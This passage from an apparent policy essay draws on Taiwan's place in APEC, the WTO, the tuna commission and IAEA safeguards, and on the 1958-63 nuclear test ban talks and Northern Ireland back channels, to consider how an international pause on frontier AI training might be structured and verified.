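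Taiwan attends APEC's meetings and joins in its declarations as a full member, but the declarations are not legally binding, so membership obliges it to do very little. Taiwan still faces limits on the rank of the officials it can send. A director-general from its foreign ministry signed a $650,000 donation to the APEC secretariat at a meeting in Shenzhen in December 2025 (Taiwan Today, 2025), but the foreign minister could not have led the delegation there. Taiwan's presidents also stay away from the leaders' summits, which began in 1993, because Beijing objects. Each year's host has the most power to exclude Taiwan, since it sends the invitations and controls the border.

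### A customs territory at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes binding rules, but its members do not have to be states. Article XII of its 1994 founding agreement also allows a separate customs territory to join if it has "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs and trade rules, and Taiwan is clearly one, whatever its political status. Taipei had already applied to the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in January 1990 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a name that lists the islands it governs.

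Beijing let Taiwan's application go ahead, but on the understanding that members would approve China's entry first. The chairman of the GATT council announced this understanding in September 1992. It also held that the titles of Taiwan's representatives would carry no implication about sovereignty, which served as a without-prejudice clause. Taiwan then had to wait while China finished much harder negotiations. Ministers approved China's membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the following day.

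Taiwan can vote in the WTO and bring cases against other members. In 2008 it joined the United States and Japan in challenging European tariffs on certain technology products, and a panel largely agreed with them. In return, Taiwan must keep its own tariffs within agreed limits and comply with rulings against it. The WTO has no general power to expel a member, so Beijing cannot easily remove Taiwan.

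Even so, China and Taiwan have been reluctant to use the rules against each other. Taiwan bans more than 2,000 mainland products. In 2023 China investigated the bans under its own trade law instead of bringing a WTO case, perhaps because a case would have meant facing Taiwan as an equal member. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it relied on each participant to complain about the others. The nine-year delay is a more obvious warning, because a pause on frontier training would achieve little if a major chip maker had to wait that long to join.

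### Binding duties for a "fishing entity"

Tuna migrate across whole oceans, so catch limits fail if a large fleet ignores them, and Taiwan has one of the largest fishing fleets in the Pacific. Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, traces the legal basis for Taiwan's participation to the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which allowed "fishing entities" to take part in conservation through regional organisations. The term refers to Taiwan's fishing activity and does not address whether Taiwan is a state.

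Taiwan took part in the conference that drew up a convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific. A treaty document sent to the US Congress described the result as a balance between the coastal states, notably the Pacific islands, and distant-water fleets, notably those of Asian "nations and entities". The conference adopted the convention in Honolulu on 4 September 2000, but Taiwan did not sign it.

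The next day Taiwan's representative signed a separate text, the *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (WCPFC, 2000). WCPFC is the commission that the convention set up. The conference invited "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part, and Chinese Taipei declared that it intended to be bound by the convention's rules once it had met its own legal requirements. The only other signatory was the conference's chairman, so no government had to sign alongside Taiwan.

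New Zealand is the convention's depositary, which means it keeps the original treaty and receives signatures and ratifications. It also keeps the original of Taiwan's arrangement. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, Taiwan notified New Zealand on 2 November 2004 that it had completed its domestic procedures and accepted the rules. A depositary had also helped a disputed state join a treaty in 1963, when East Germany signed the nuclear test ban.

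The convention gives a fishing entity that has accepted the rules much the same position as a state. It can take part in the commission's work, including its decisions, and must comply with the decisions made. If it cannot settle a dispute with another member, either of them can demand binding arbitration. The attendance list for the commission's 21st session, in Fiji, has Taiwan's delegation under "MEMBER - Chinese Taipei", led by the head of the deep-sea division of Taiwan's fisheries agency (WCPFC). Taiwan's Ministry of Agriculture defines the convention's waters as a separate area in its regulations for Taiwan's Pacific tuna boats.

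Under rules the commission adopted in 2006, members' inspectors may also board each other's fishing boats on the high seas. These rules apply between a state and a fishing entity only if the state has notified the commission that it agrees. A government that does not want Taiwanese inspectors on its boats, or its own inspectors on Taiwanese boats, can therefore stay out of these inspections without preventing other members from taking part. A similar option would be useful in an AI agreement, but a state that opted out of all inspections would undermine a pause.

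China belongs to the same commission. A text from the South Pacific's fisheries organisation, SPRFMO (2023), also lists both China and the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity" among those who signed the concluding document of a later conference on South Pacific fishing. Beijing can probably tolerate the formula because it confines Taiwan's status to fishing. Members also have a practical reason not to push Taiwan out, since its boats would then keep fishing with no duty to respect the limits.

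### Inspectors without a seat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, although Taiwan cannot join the agency. The inspections are part of its safeguards, which also use records and reports to show whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (IAEA, 1969) reproduces one agreement with Taiwan, which covered a research reactor that Canada supplied. A broader agreement was signed in Vienna on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN General Assembly expelled Taipei's representatives. Three days later, the IAEA's board recognised the People's Republic as the only government that could represent China at the agency.

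The agency, the United States and the Republic of China (as Taiwan's government still calls itself) signed the second agreement. IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) shows that it built on a 1955 cooperation agreement between the United States and Taiwan. The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material under that earlier agreement, and had the right to check how Taiwan used them. Under the new agreement, the agency took over the checking. It keeps an inventory of everything covered, and Taiwan promises not to use any listed item for a military purpose.

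The two governments normally report a delivery within two weeks of its arrival, giving the quantity, composition, sender and recipient. Taiwan must also report any plutonium or similar material it produces with the listed equipment. If Taiwan and the agency disagree about the amount, the agency's calculation applies until they settle the matter. The agency may request information and carry out inspections.

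Excluding Taiwan from the agency did not free its reactors from supervision, because the United States kept its own right to apply safeguards. That right is suspended only while an item is on the agency's inventory. If the agency can no longer vouch for an item, the item comes off the inventory automatically and the American right takes effect again. The agency may then give the United States the information it needs to apply safeguards.

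Inspections continued after 1971. A list of Chinese diplomatic documents at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, shows that the agency was preparing an inspection for May or June 1972. That November, the Canadian embassy in Beijing contacted China's foreign ministry about the need to continue inspections. Canada evidently thought Beijing's attitude mattered, although China did not join the agency until 1984.

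The arrangement did not stop Taiwan from trying to acquire the means to build a bomb. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a spy for American intelligence, left for the United States after supplying the decisive evidence of secret weapons work. The United States, Taiwan's main arms supplier, then forced Taipei to close the Canadian reactor. Inspectors without such a power behind them might have achieved much less.

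Since then Taiwan has accepted more scrutiny. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025), Taiwan's nuclear regulator exchanged letters with the agency in 1998 to bring in the Additional Protocol, which adds wider checks to safeguards agreements, and did so sooner than most of the agency's member states. Inspections may be unannounced. Since 1995 Taiwan has posted a nuclear expert to its representative office in Austria to deal with the agency.

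Taiwan has no vote in the IAEA, which also uses a less welcome name for it. A footnote in a 2025 IAEA report refers to it as "And Taiwan, China", and another states that the names used in the report do not imply any opinion by the agency. An opinion article in Defense One (2020) argued that Taiwan's good record on non-proliferation gave it an especially strong case for admission. In practice, the record also weakens that case, because the agency's members already have the inspections they want without admitting Taiwan.

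Any of the three signatories can end the agreement on six months' notice, but plutonium that Taiwan has already produced stays under safeguards until the agency releases it. Beijing isn't a party, so it can't end the agreement. The arrangement continued after Washington switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. Since 2014 it has been based on a new cooperation agreement between the unofficial American and Taiwanese offices that do the work of embassies.

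### The test in Shenzhen

APEC involves no inspections, so a host has little to lose by making Taiwan's attendance difficult. China's turn to host in 2026 showed how far the 1991 compromise still held. Taiwan had begun to worry in 2024. Chinese legal guidelines published that June allowed the death penalty in extreme cases for "diehard" supporters of Taiwan's independence. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Apec representative says no handshake or dialogue with China's Xi* reported that Taiwan feared China might use them against visiting officials from Taiwan and other APEC members.

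China gave a written guarantee that year to protect all delegates and let them enter and leave freely, according to Swissinfo's *Taiwán pide a China garantizar su participación segura y en igualdad* (2025). Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said the commitment also covered equal participation, and complained in November 2025 that China had since "added a lot of conditions" (Korea JoongAng Daily). Beijing answered that the key to Taiwan's attendance was the one-China principle and the APEC memorandum, not safety, according to Jurnalul's *China respinge îngrijorările Taiwanului privind siguranța găzduirii APEC în 2026* (2025). The US State Department also insisted on full and equal participation, which it said China had affirmed in its offer to host, according to The Japan News' *Taiwan Must Be Allowed Equal Participation When China Hosts APEC, US Says* (2025).

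Taiwan's labour and finance ministers attended APEC meetings in China during 2026 without incident, but Taiwan protested about the invitation to the leaders' summit, which arrived by email. An unnamed official said that it was not a formal invitation and did not use the name "Chinese Taipei", according to UA.News' *Taiwan protests to China over APEC summit invitation arrangements*. In 2014, when relations were better, a Chinese official delivered the invitation by hand in Taipei. In 2001, Beijing sent an unsigned fax and refused to accept a former vice-president as Taiwan's envoy, and Taiwan boycotted the summit.

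This time Taiwan protested but did not rule out attending. On 3 November its premier said the government was still seeking a formal invitation and was in no hurry to decide whether to send anyone (Soha, *Nhân vật sừng sỏ xuất hiện tại APEC*, 2026). Eight days later the president's office named Stan Shih and asked Beijing for a written guarantee of "equality, dignity and security" (The Straits Times). It is unclear whether Beijing gave one.

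The two governments never agreed on why Shih could attend. Beijing said it was applying the one-China principle, while Taipei insisted that the principle had nothing to do with his attendance. They had signed different memoranda in 1991, so each could cite its own, and they did not have to settle the disagreement before Shih travelled.

Shih was a safe choice because Taiwan usually sends a business figure or former official, and he had already represented it at the 2007 summit in Sydney. As the founder of a computer company, he could also talk about chips and AI without sounding like a diplomat.

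Shih's hosts were polite but kept him at the edge of events. At the banquet they put Taiwan's delegation in the last row, at table 27 of 38, and in the group photograph he stood at the end of the back row, according to NOWnews' *兩天兩度握手習近平！施振榮再握川普、普丁* (2026). Alphabetical seating at the leaders' session the next day protected him better than the host's discretion had. It put him between the leaders of Singapore and Thailand, where the 1991 declaration had placed "Chinese Taipei".

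Shih had spoken with leaders of 13 of the 21 members by the end of the banquet, according to the delegation. He shook hands with Trump and Vladimir Putin, and with Xi for a second time. A deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council spoke briefly with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (World Journal). The 1991 compromise on rank had restricted foreign ministry officials, but Taiwan could send a security official instead.

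Shih said afterwards that he had taken part on equal terms and had talked with Trump, but did not say what about, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026). He also urged the other economies to share responsibility for guiding AI beyond computing power towards "true wisdom". The delegation called its treatment not entirely satisfactory but acceptable. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a separate meeting without Taiwan. Chang Teng-chi of National Taiwan University was less impressed with the delegation's gains: "Form was substance, and substance was hollow" (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026)).

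### Who thinks the formula gives away too much

Many people in Taiwan dislike the name "Chinese Taipei" because it omits the name they use for their country and suggests that they belong to China. In 2018, campaigners forced a referendum on whether to compete as "Taiwan" in the Olympics and other international sport. After the International Olympic Committee warned that Taiwan could lose its place, about 55 per cent of voters rejected the change. Most voters preferred competing as "Chinese Taipei" to risking exclusion, though this doesn't show that they liked the name.

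Beijing, by contrast, complains that Taiwan's officials use meetings to build the relations that the name was supposed to rule out. It accepts the name only as an expression of one China. Jurnalul reported that China protested when Taiwan's envoy met Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, at the 2025 summit in South Korea. Beijing's concern has some basis, since Taiwan values these summits largely for such contacts. But 35 years of shared meetings have not led any APEC member to recognise Taiwan.

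A more serious objection is that Taiwan's access can depend on Beijing's goodwill. The experience of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's members, supports this. From 2009 to 2016 Taiwan attended as an observer called "Chinese Taipei", on an invitation that the organisation's head renewed each year. The invitations stopped in 2017, after Tsai Ing-wen, whose party rejects the one-China principle, became president, and they did not resume even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Keeping the same name did not secure Taiwan's place, because that place depended on the yearly invitation rather than on a treaty or membership rule.

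Taiwan's usefulness did not prevent its exclusion from international health meetings, partly because it had promised in 2006 to follow the international health regulations voluntarily. Other countries could expect its cooperation whether or not they let it in. The tuna commission's members, however, would lose Taiwan's binding commitment if they excluded it, which gives them a reason to resist pressure from Beijing.

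A chip agreement could give its members the same reason by writing Taiwan's place into the founding text and making Taiwan's duties depend on that place. Beijing would still have to accept a text that named Taiwan in some form. It would also be suspicious if the United States, which restricts China's access to chips, held the same reserve powers as in the nuclear agreement. But China would want to know how many advanced chips the United States was receiving, and Taiwan's factories would be among the best places to find out.

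## The nuclear test ban: experts first, then a pause, then a treaty

Taiwan joined inspection systems whose methods other governments had already worked out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had no agreed methods when they began serious talks on banning nuclear tests in 1958, and they disagreed on whether to work them out before or after promising to stop testing. Over the next five years they held a conference of scientists, stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty, and then signed a partial ban. East Germany also joined the treaty, although the United States did not accept that it was a state.

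Fear of fallout had pushed the governments to talk. In 1954 radioactive debris from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* [comprehensive test ban treaty]). Moscow at first wanted a ban before any inspection because it suspected inspectors would spy, while Washington wanted inspection first because it thought a closed society could test in secret.

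### Two panels and a narrow question

In a letter in April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study how to detect nuclear tests. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and added that they would not prejudice either side's position. The Soviet government took the proposal to mean that a ban would follow, while the US government wanted to find out whether a ban was possible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that scientists could not settle a political matter, but he agreed on 9 May. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the negotiations, reports that his agreement surprised most American policy-makers, who had not decided what to do if he accepted.

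The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. The governments called each side simply a panel of experts. The Western panel came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern panel from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Moscow wanted equal numbers of countries on each side to avoid being outvoted and to be acknowledged as the West's equal. The Western powers had refused it this parity at the United Nations months before. They could grant it more easily in a meeting of scientists outside the UN, although UN staff ran the building and the Secretary-General sent an observer.

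The People's Republic of China had no seat at the experts' talks. Washington told its experts that any control system must eventually cover the Chinese mainland, partly because the Soviet Union might otherwise test there. But the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, so its experts could not mention China and had to ask for a "worldwide" system. This was cruder than the naming formulas used for Taiwan, since it kept the disputed government out of the text. The experts' report gave the number of control posts for each continent and named no countries. The experts therefore assumed the cooperation of the Beijing government, which nobody had consulted.

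The conference's only task was to work out how to detect violations of a possible agreement to stop testing. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get a promise that tests would end if the experts succeeded. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville, an American adviser to the Western panel, says they then asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

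A second conference that year shows how much the narrow question helped. In November, experts from East and West met in Geneva, again in equal numbers, to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Americans wanted to examine missiles and aircraft, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss troop cuts and nuclear weapons in Germany. Each side refused to discuss the other's topics, and the conference ended after six weeks without agreement.

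### A control system built on one explosion

The experts on nuclear tests agreed on four means of detection: sound waves in air and water, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. These would reveal most explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans. A test deep underground, however, releases no debris and can be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The main way to tell the two apart was to check the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on every side, whereas an earthquake usually pulls it inwards in some directions.

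The experts had only one underground nuclear explosion to work from, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT. They also had to choose the smallest explosion the system should detect, and the number of posts it needed depended heavily on that choice.

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By Western estimates, would identify 5 per cent of one-kiloton explosions and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton ones |
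| First Western design | About 650 | Would identify 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions |
| British compromise | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | Would recognise about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion |

The two panels adopted the British compromise. Moscow feared that flights to collect debris would be used for spying, so the panels agreed that a country's own aircraft would do any sampling over its territory, on routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers on board. They also accepted that inspectors might visit the site of a suspicious event.

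Scoville counted the flights, the posts on Soviet soil and the inspections as major political concessions by Moscow. Before the conference, many in the American delegation had suspected the Soviet Union of planning to test in secret while a ban held back the West. He wrote that all the Western representatives he had discussed this with had since changed their minds. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating.

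But choosing five kilotons meant judging how much undetected testing a government could tolerate, which seismology could not settle. James Fisk, the physicist who led the Western panel, tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the risk acceptable, and got no assurance. The Soviet panel included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, but the Americans had brought only junior ones. Many of the Western scientists seem to have realised only towards the end that they were writing the basis for a treaty.

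The Western panel also refused to discuss who would staff the posts, saying this was political. By February 1959 the diplomats were deadlocked over this question, according to Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from the time. The West wanted international staff. The Soviet Union asked how it could be sure that such people would not defame it or cover up for the other side.

### The same data, read in two ways

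The technical agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions, and in January its negotiators reported that the new data made detection look much harder. They said the number of earthquakes that resembled an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate, and that the agreed network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, instead of five.

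American scientists then theorised that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. They estimated that this might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, although an American review panel thought ten was more likely. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on finding ways round it.

Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to examine the new evidence, and this time they split by nationality. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructed the dispute from the verbatim records. The Soviet scientists said the American seismograph did not match the specification agreed in 1958. They also wanted to exclude readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where seismic waves arrive weakly. The Americans insisted on using every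 reading.

The choice of data changed the formula for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

- American formula: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet formula: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The American and Soviet estimates of seismic magnitude almost agreed for a 20-kiloton explosion, at about 4.95 and 5.07 respectively. For a one-kiloton explosion, the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet side 4.2. This difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. By the American estimate, a one-kiloton test could be hidden among 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

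Neither formula matched later measurements. Richards and Zavales cite measurements from 1981 that put a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, roughly halfway between the two formulas' predictions, although the scales used in 1959 were slightly different. They also say that the American warnings were badly wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

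Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, helped present the cavity theory even though it weakened the case for one. The evidence was thin enough for honest people to interpret it differently, and their fears influenced how they did. The Americans worried about failing to detect a test, and the Soviet scientists wanted to save the 1958 report, which their chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated almost as a legal text.

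The technical agreement prepared the way for a political one by bringing the diplomats to the table within ten weeks and drawing out Soviet concessions that might not have come otherwise. But the figure of 170 to 180 posts, which governed the negotiations for three years, hid a disagreement about how much risk each side would accept. The experts could have reduced the damage by stating how uncertain their numbers were and agreeing in advance how to revise them. They wrote that the methods would probably improve, but they included no procedure for what to do if new data made the problem look worse.

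### Three promises and no treaty

The pause in testing began while the experts' report still looked sound. The Soviet Union had announced on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, that it would stop if the United States and Britain did. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of tests and a control system based on their report. The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October if the Soviet Union did not test. Britain made the same offer. All three governments tested heavily in the weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in early November.

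After that, the pause rested on separate announcements, which the governments revised. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pauses to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, TIME reported. In December Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The United States still did not test for another 20 months.

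The pause held partly because whichever side tested first would take the blame, a risk TIME saw for Washington. Each side could also easily detect large explosions in the atmosphere with its own equipment. Stopping was a small sacrifice at first, because the weapons laboratories had many new results to study.

Nobody could be sure whether a country was secretly testing underground. Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, said in 1962 that his country's scientists had recorded hundreds of signals during the pause, some of which might have looked like secret tests. The United States had not asked about them for fear of upsetting the negotiations. Without an agreed way to raise doubts, suspicions could build up during the pause even if every signal was an earthquake.

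Other pressures grew. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing in order to develop small battlefield weapons. The Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, a list of American government papers, shows that on 8 August 1961 the White House requested a standby plan for new tests.

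The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during the crisis over the Berlin Wall, that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962.

Moscow broke the pause openly, as Scoville had predicted, so better detection would not have helped. It had prepared a large series of tests during the pause, and no network of seismographs could have detected the preparations. The political scientist Henry Kissinger had warned in October 1958 that the Soviet Union might use a temporary halt in this way.

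Washington concluded that it should not rely on another unpoliced pause. When India appealed to the nuclear powers in April 1962 not to test while talks continued, the Western governments replied that they would stop only under a treaty with effective controls. In 1963 the American military chiefs said they would support a treaty only if the United States kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to test again. Moscow's conclusions are harder to establish. It had gained a series of tests but done some damage to its reputation. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records that by November 1961 Moscow had accepted an American proposal to reopen the Geneva talks, so the damage was evidently bearable.

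### Leaving out the hardest part

The talks resumed in March 1962 in a larger body of 18 countries, eight of which belonged to neither alliance. The three nuclear powers bargained in a subcommittee, while the others studied the record and suggested how to proceed. Brazil's foreign minister proposed that the powers immediately stop the tests that everyone could already detect without inspectors. Eisenhower had offered a similar partial ban in 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected it.

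In April the eight countries proposed an international commission of scientists to examine suspicious events. Their memorandum said that a government "could invite" the commission to visit. An earlier draft had stated more clearly that governments must accept inspections, but India's delegate, Arthur Lall, insisted on softening it. When the Americans and the British asked whether visits would be compulsory, the eight refused to interpret their own text. The ambiguity let both sides receive the proposal politely, but left it uncertain whether any inspections would take place.

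Inspection remained the obstacle. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet officials worried that inspections could lead to spying that would expose how greatly they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons.

After the Cuban missile crisis brought the two powers close to war in October 1962, both tried harder to agree. In July 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the rest in less than two weeks. The treaty that the three foreign ministers signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each government would rely on its own equipment to detect tests. Any party could withdraw on three months' notice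 if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, so a government that followed the rules could no longer resume the banned tests without notice.

The ban broadly matched the areas where the experts of 1958 had plenty of evidence. They had analysed hundreds of observations of explosions in the air and had agreed fairly easily about the oceans. The governments also banned tests in space, although neither side had reported any experience of detecting them there and the experts had recommended no system for doing so.

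### Three places to sign

The negotiators wanted as many countries as possible to join, including East Germany, because tests would still be allowed on the territory of any Soviet ally left out of the ban. But the United States, Britain and West Germany did not recognise the East German government. If Washington had been the treaty's only depositary, it would have had to accept or reject East Germany's signature. Moscow would have faced the same problem with Taiwan. The UN Secretary-General could not easily have decided which disputed governments counted as states.

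The treaty avoided the choice by naming three depositaries: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It was open to "all States", and a government could join by signing and ratifying in any one of the three capitals. The procedure for East Germany went as follows:

1. East Germany signed in Moscow on 8 August 1963, and the Soviet Union, which recognised it, accepted the signature.
2. East Germany ratified there in December and so bound itself to the same rules as everyone else.
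3. The United States and Britain received no East German signature of their own. They could disregard the one in Moscow as an act of recognition, while still expecting East Germany to keep its promise.

The UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* records who joined the treaty in London. It includes the Federal Republic of Germany, which signed on 19 August, but not the German Democratic Republic.

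Kennedy told the Senate on 8 August that joining the treaty could "in no way accord or even imply recognition" of a regime that the United States did not already recognise. West Germany was still uneasy about sharing a treaty with East Germany. It signed only after its allies had reassured it, and did so in all three capitals. The choice of capitals also helped the Soviet Union, which recognised Beijing. Taiwan's government signed in Washington later that month, so the Soviet Union did not have to deal with it. As an extra precaution, Dahomey, now Benin, declared that its signature was not de facto recognition of other states.

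Governments reused the arrangement, with the same three depositaries, in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The arrangement became less necessary after both German states joined the United Nations in 1973. The United States opened diplomatic relations with East Germany the following year, 11 years after both had joined the test ban treaty.

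Binding commitments can therefore come before recognition. It is less clear from this case whether a pause can too, because the three governments that stopped testing in 1958 already recognised one another, though they lacked trust and an agreed text. East Germany was also an easy case, since it had no nuclear weapons and gave up very little by promising not to test them.

### The governments that stayed out

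China and France refused to sign. Having three depositaries did not help, because both countries objected to the bargain itself, in which governments that had finished hundreds of tests asked latecomers not to start. China could have signed in Moscow or London, since the Soviet Union and Britain both recognised it, but it condemned the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb in October 1964. France had told Khrushchev as early as July 1958 that it would accept a test ban only together with other disarmament. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

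The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, insisted in March 1962 that France must sign any test ban. The three powers dropped that condition a year later and accepted a treaty without two of the governments most likely to test. They could tolerate this because they were so far ahead. Those governments' absence also let them learn from tests they could no longer carry out themselves. National Security Archive (2013) describes an American programme that monitored French explosions and collected data on weapons effects, despite objections from State Department officials that this amounted to taking part.

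Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, about one a week, and conclude that it did not hold back weapons development by the superpowers. The treaty dealt with the fallout that had alarmed the public, which probably weakened demand for anything stronger. In the preamble, the parties promised to seek an end to all test explosions, but governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996. By the late 1960s, seismologists had reached the standard of detection that Washington wanted in 1963.

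### Explosions and training runs

In 1958 governments carried out every nuclear test, so three leaders could stop testing by ordering their own officials to stop. Private companies train most frontier AI models, so a president who announced a pause would need either the legal power to impose it on them or their consent, and a rival would want proof of one or the other. Companies would also have to supply much of the evidence for an AI version of the Conference of Experts. At the original conference in Geneva, neither side would reveal how well its own detection system worked, and companies would have further reasons to withhold information because they have trade secrets to protect.

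Other countries can also detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from its sound, radio waves and debris. A training run emits nothing comparable, and from outside a data centre it can look like ordinary commercial computing. An AI pause therefore could not rely on distant instruments the way the 1963 treaty did.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking large-scale AI development could become no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. He recommended developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and building an incomplete system early so that governments could extend it quickly once they had the will. The network designed in 1958 supports that advice. Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have performed about ten times better than Washington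 required in 1963, had it been built.

A laboratory that expects a pause to be short can store up ideas and try them all when it ends, as weapons designers could during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. AI companies could do the same with new training methods, which they can develop in small experiments that a limit on large training runs would not cover. The longer the pause lasted, the more a company would have ready when it ended, and the more its rivals would fear being second to restart.

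## Northern Ireland: admission by conduct and votes

East Germany joined the test ban without having to meet the governments that refused to recognise it. The parties in Northern Ireland could not avoid one another, because they were arguing over how to govern the place where they all lived. Unionists, mostly Protestant, wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, mostly Catholic, wanted it to join the Republic of Ireland. By the early 1990s the conflict had killed more than 3,000 people.

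Sinn Féin was the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule. Unionist parties and the British government held that a party with a private army should not be admitted to talks. Supporters of the IRA and Sinn Féin, who called themselves republicans, replied that British rule itself was illegitimate.

The two sides also disagreed about who could settle the question, as McBride describes in *Making of the Joint Declaration*. Republicans wanted the whole island to vote as a single unit, which it had last done in 1918, when Sinn Féin won a landslide. British governments had promised unionists that Northern Ireland would leave the United Kingdom only if a majority of its own people agreed, a condition that became known as the consent principle. Nationalists were a majority on the island and unionists a majority in Northern Ireland, so accepting the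 other side's electorate practically meant conceding the result.

### Messages that either side could deny

The two sides could not meet openly, so they began with a back channel. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) describes it as a chain. Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, talked to John Hume, the leader of the moderate nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP). Hume talked to Irish officials, who talked to British officials. The public knew about some of these conversations, but not that the people in the middle were passing messages between Adams and the British.

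A back channel of this kind requires neither side to recognise the other. It can start before anyone has met the usual conditions for talks, such as a ceasefire. The IRA went on fighting while the messages passed, and Adams's speeches stayed as fierce. If an outsider finds out, leaders can say nobody authorised the contact. Pruitt adds that people bargain more freely in private. They have no audience to impress and fewer colleagues to veto a concession, and they can withdraw a proposal that gains no support.

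*Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (Pruitt, 2015) reports that the chain operated for about nine years. An intermediary also carried messages between British intelligence and Sinn Féin's deputy leader during this period. Two channels were better than one because each side could compare what it heard through them. When a reporter exposed the intelligence channel, the embarrassed leaders shut it down and made excuses, but the longer chain survived.

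Similar secret contacts in South Africa and before the Oslo accords brought opponents face to face, and they became friendly. Pruitt thinks the parties in Northern Ireland kept their distance because the British and the unionists only needed the IRA to stop attacking them, whereas South Africa's white leaders needed the African National Congress to calm the townships and help end sanctions. This is plausible, though the IRA's campaign was also the bloodiest of the three.

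A back channel leaves out people who can later wreck the deal. Pruitt's remedy is to build a broad coalition in the centre before relying on what a few people agreed in secret. In Northern Ireland, that meant bringing in unionists, who would have to share power with whoever was admitted to the talks.

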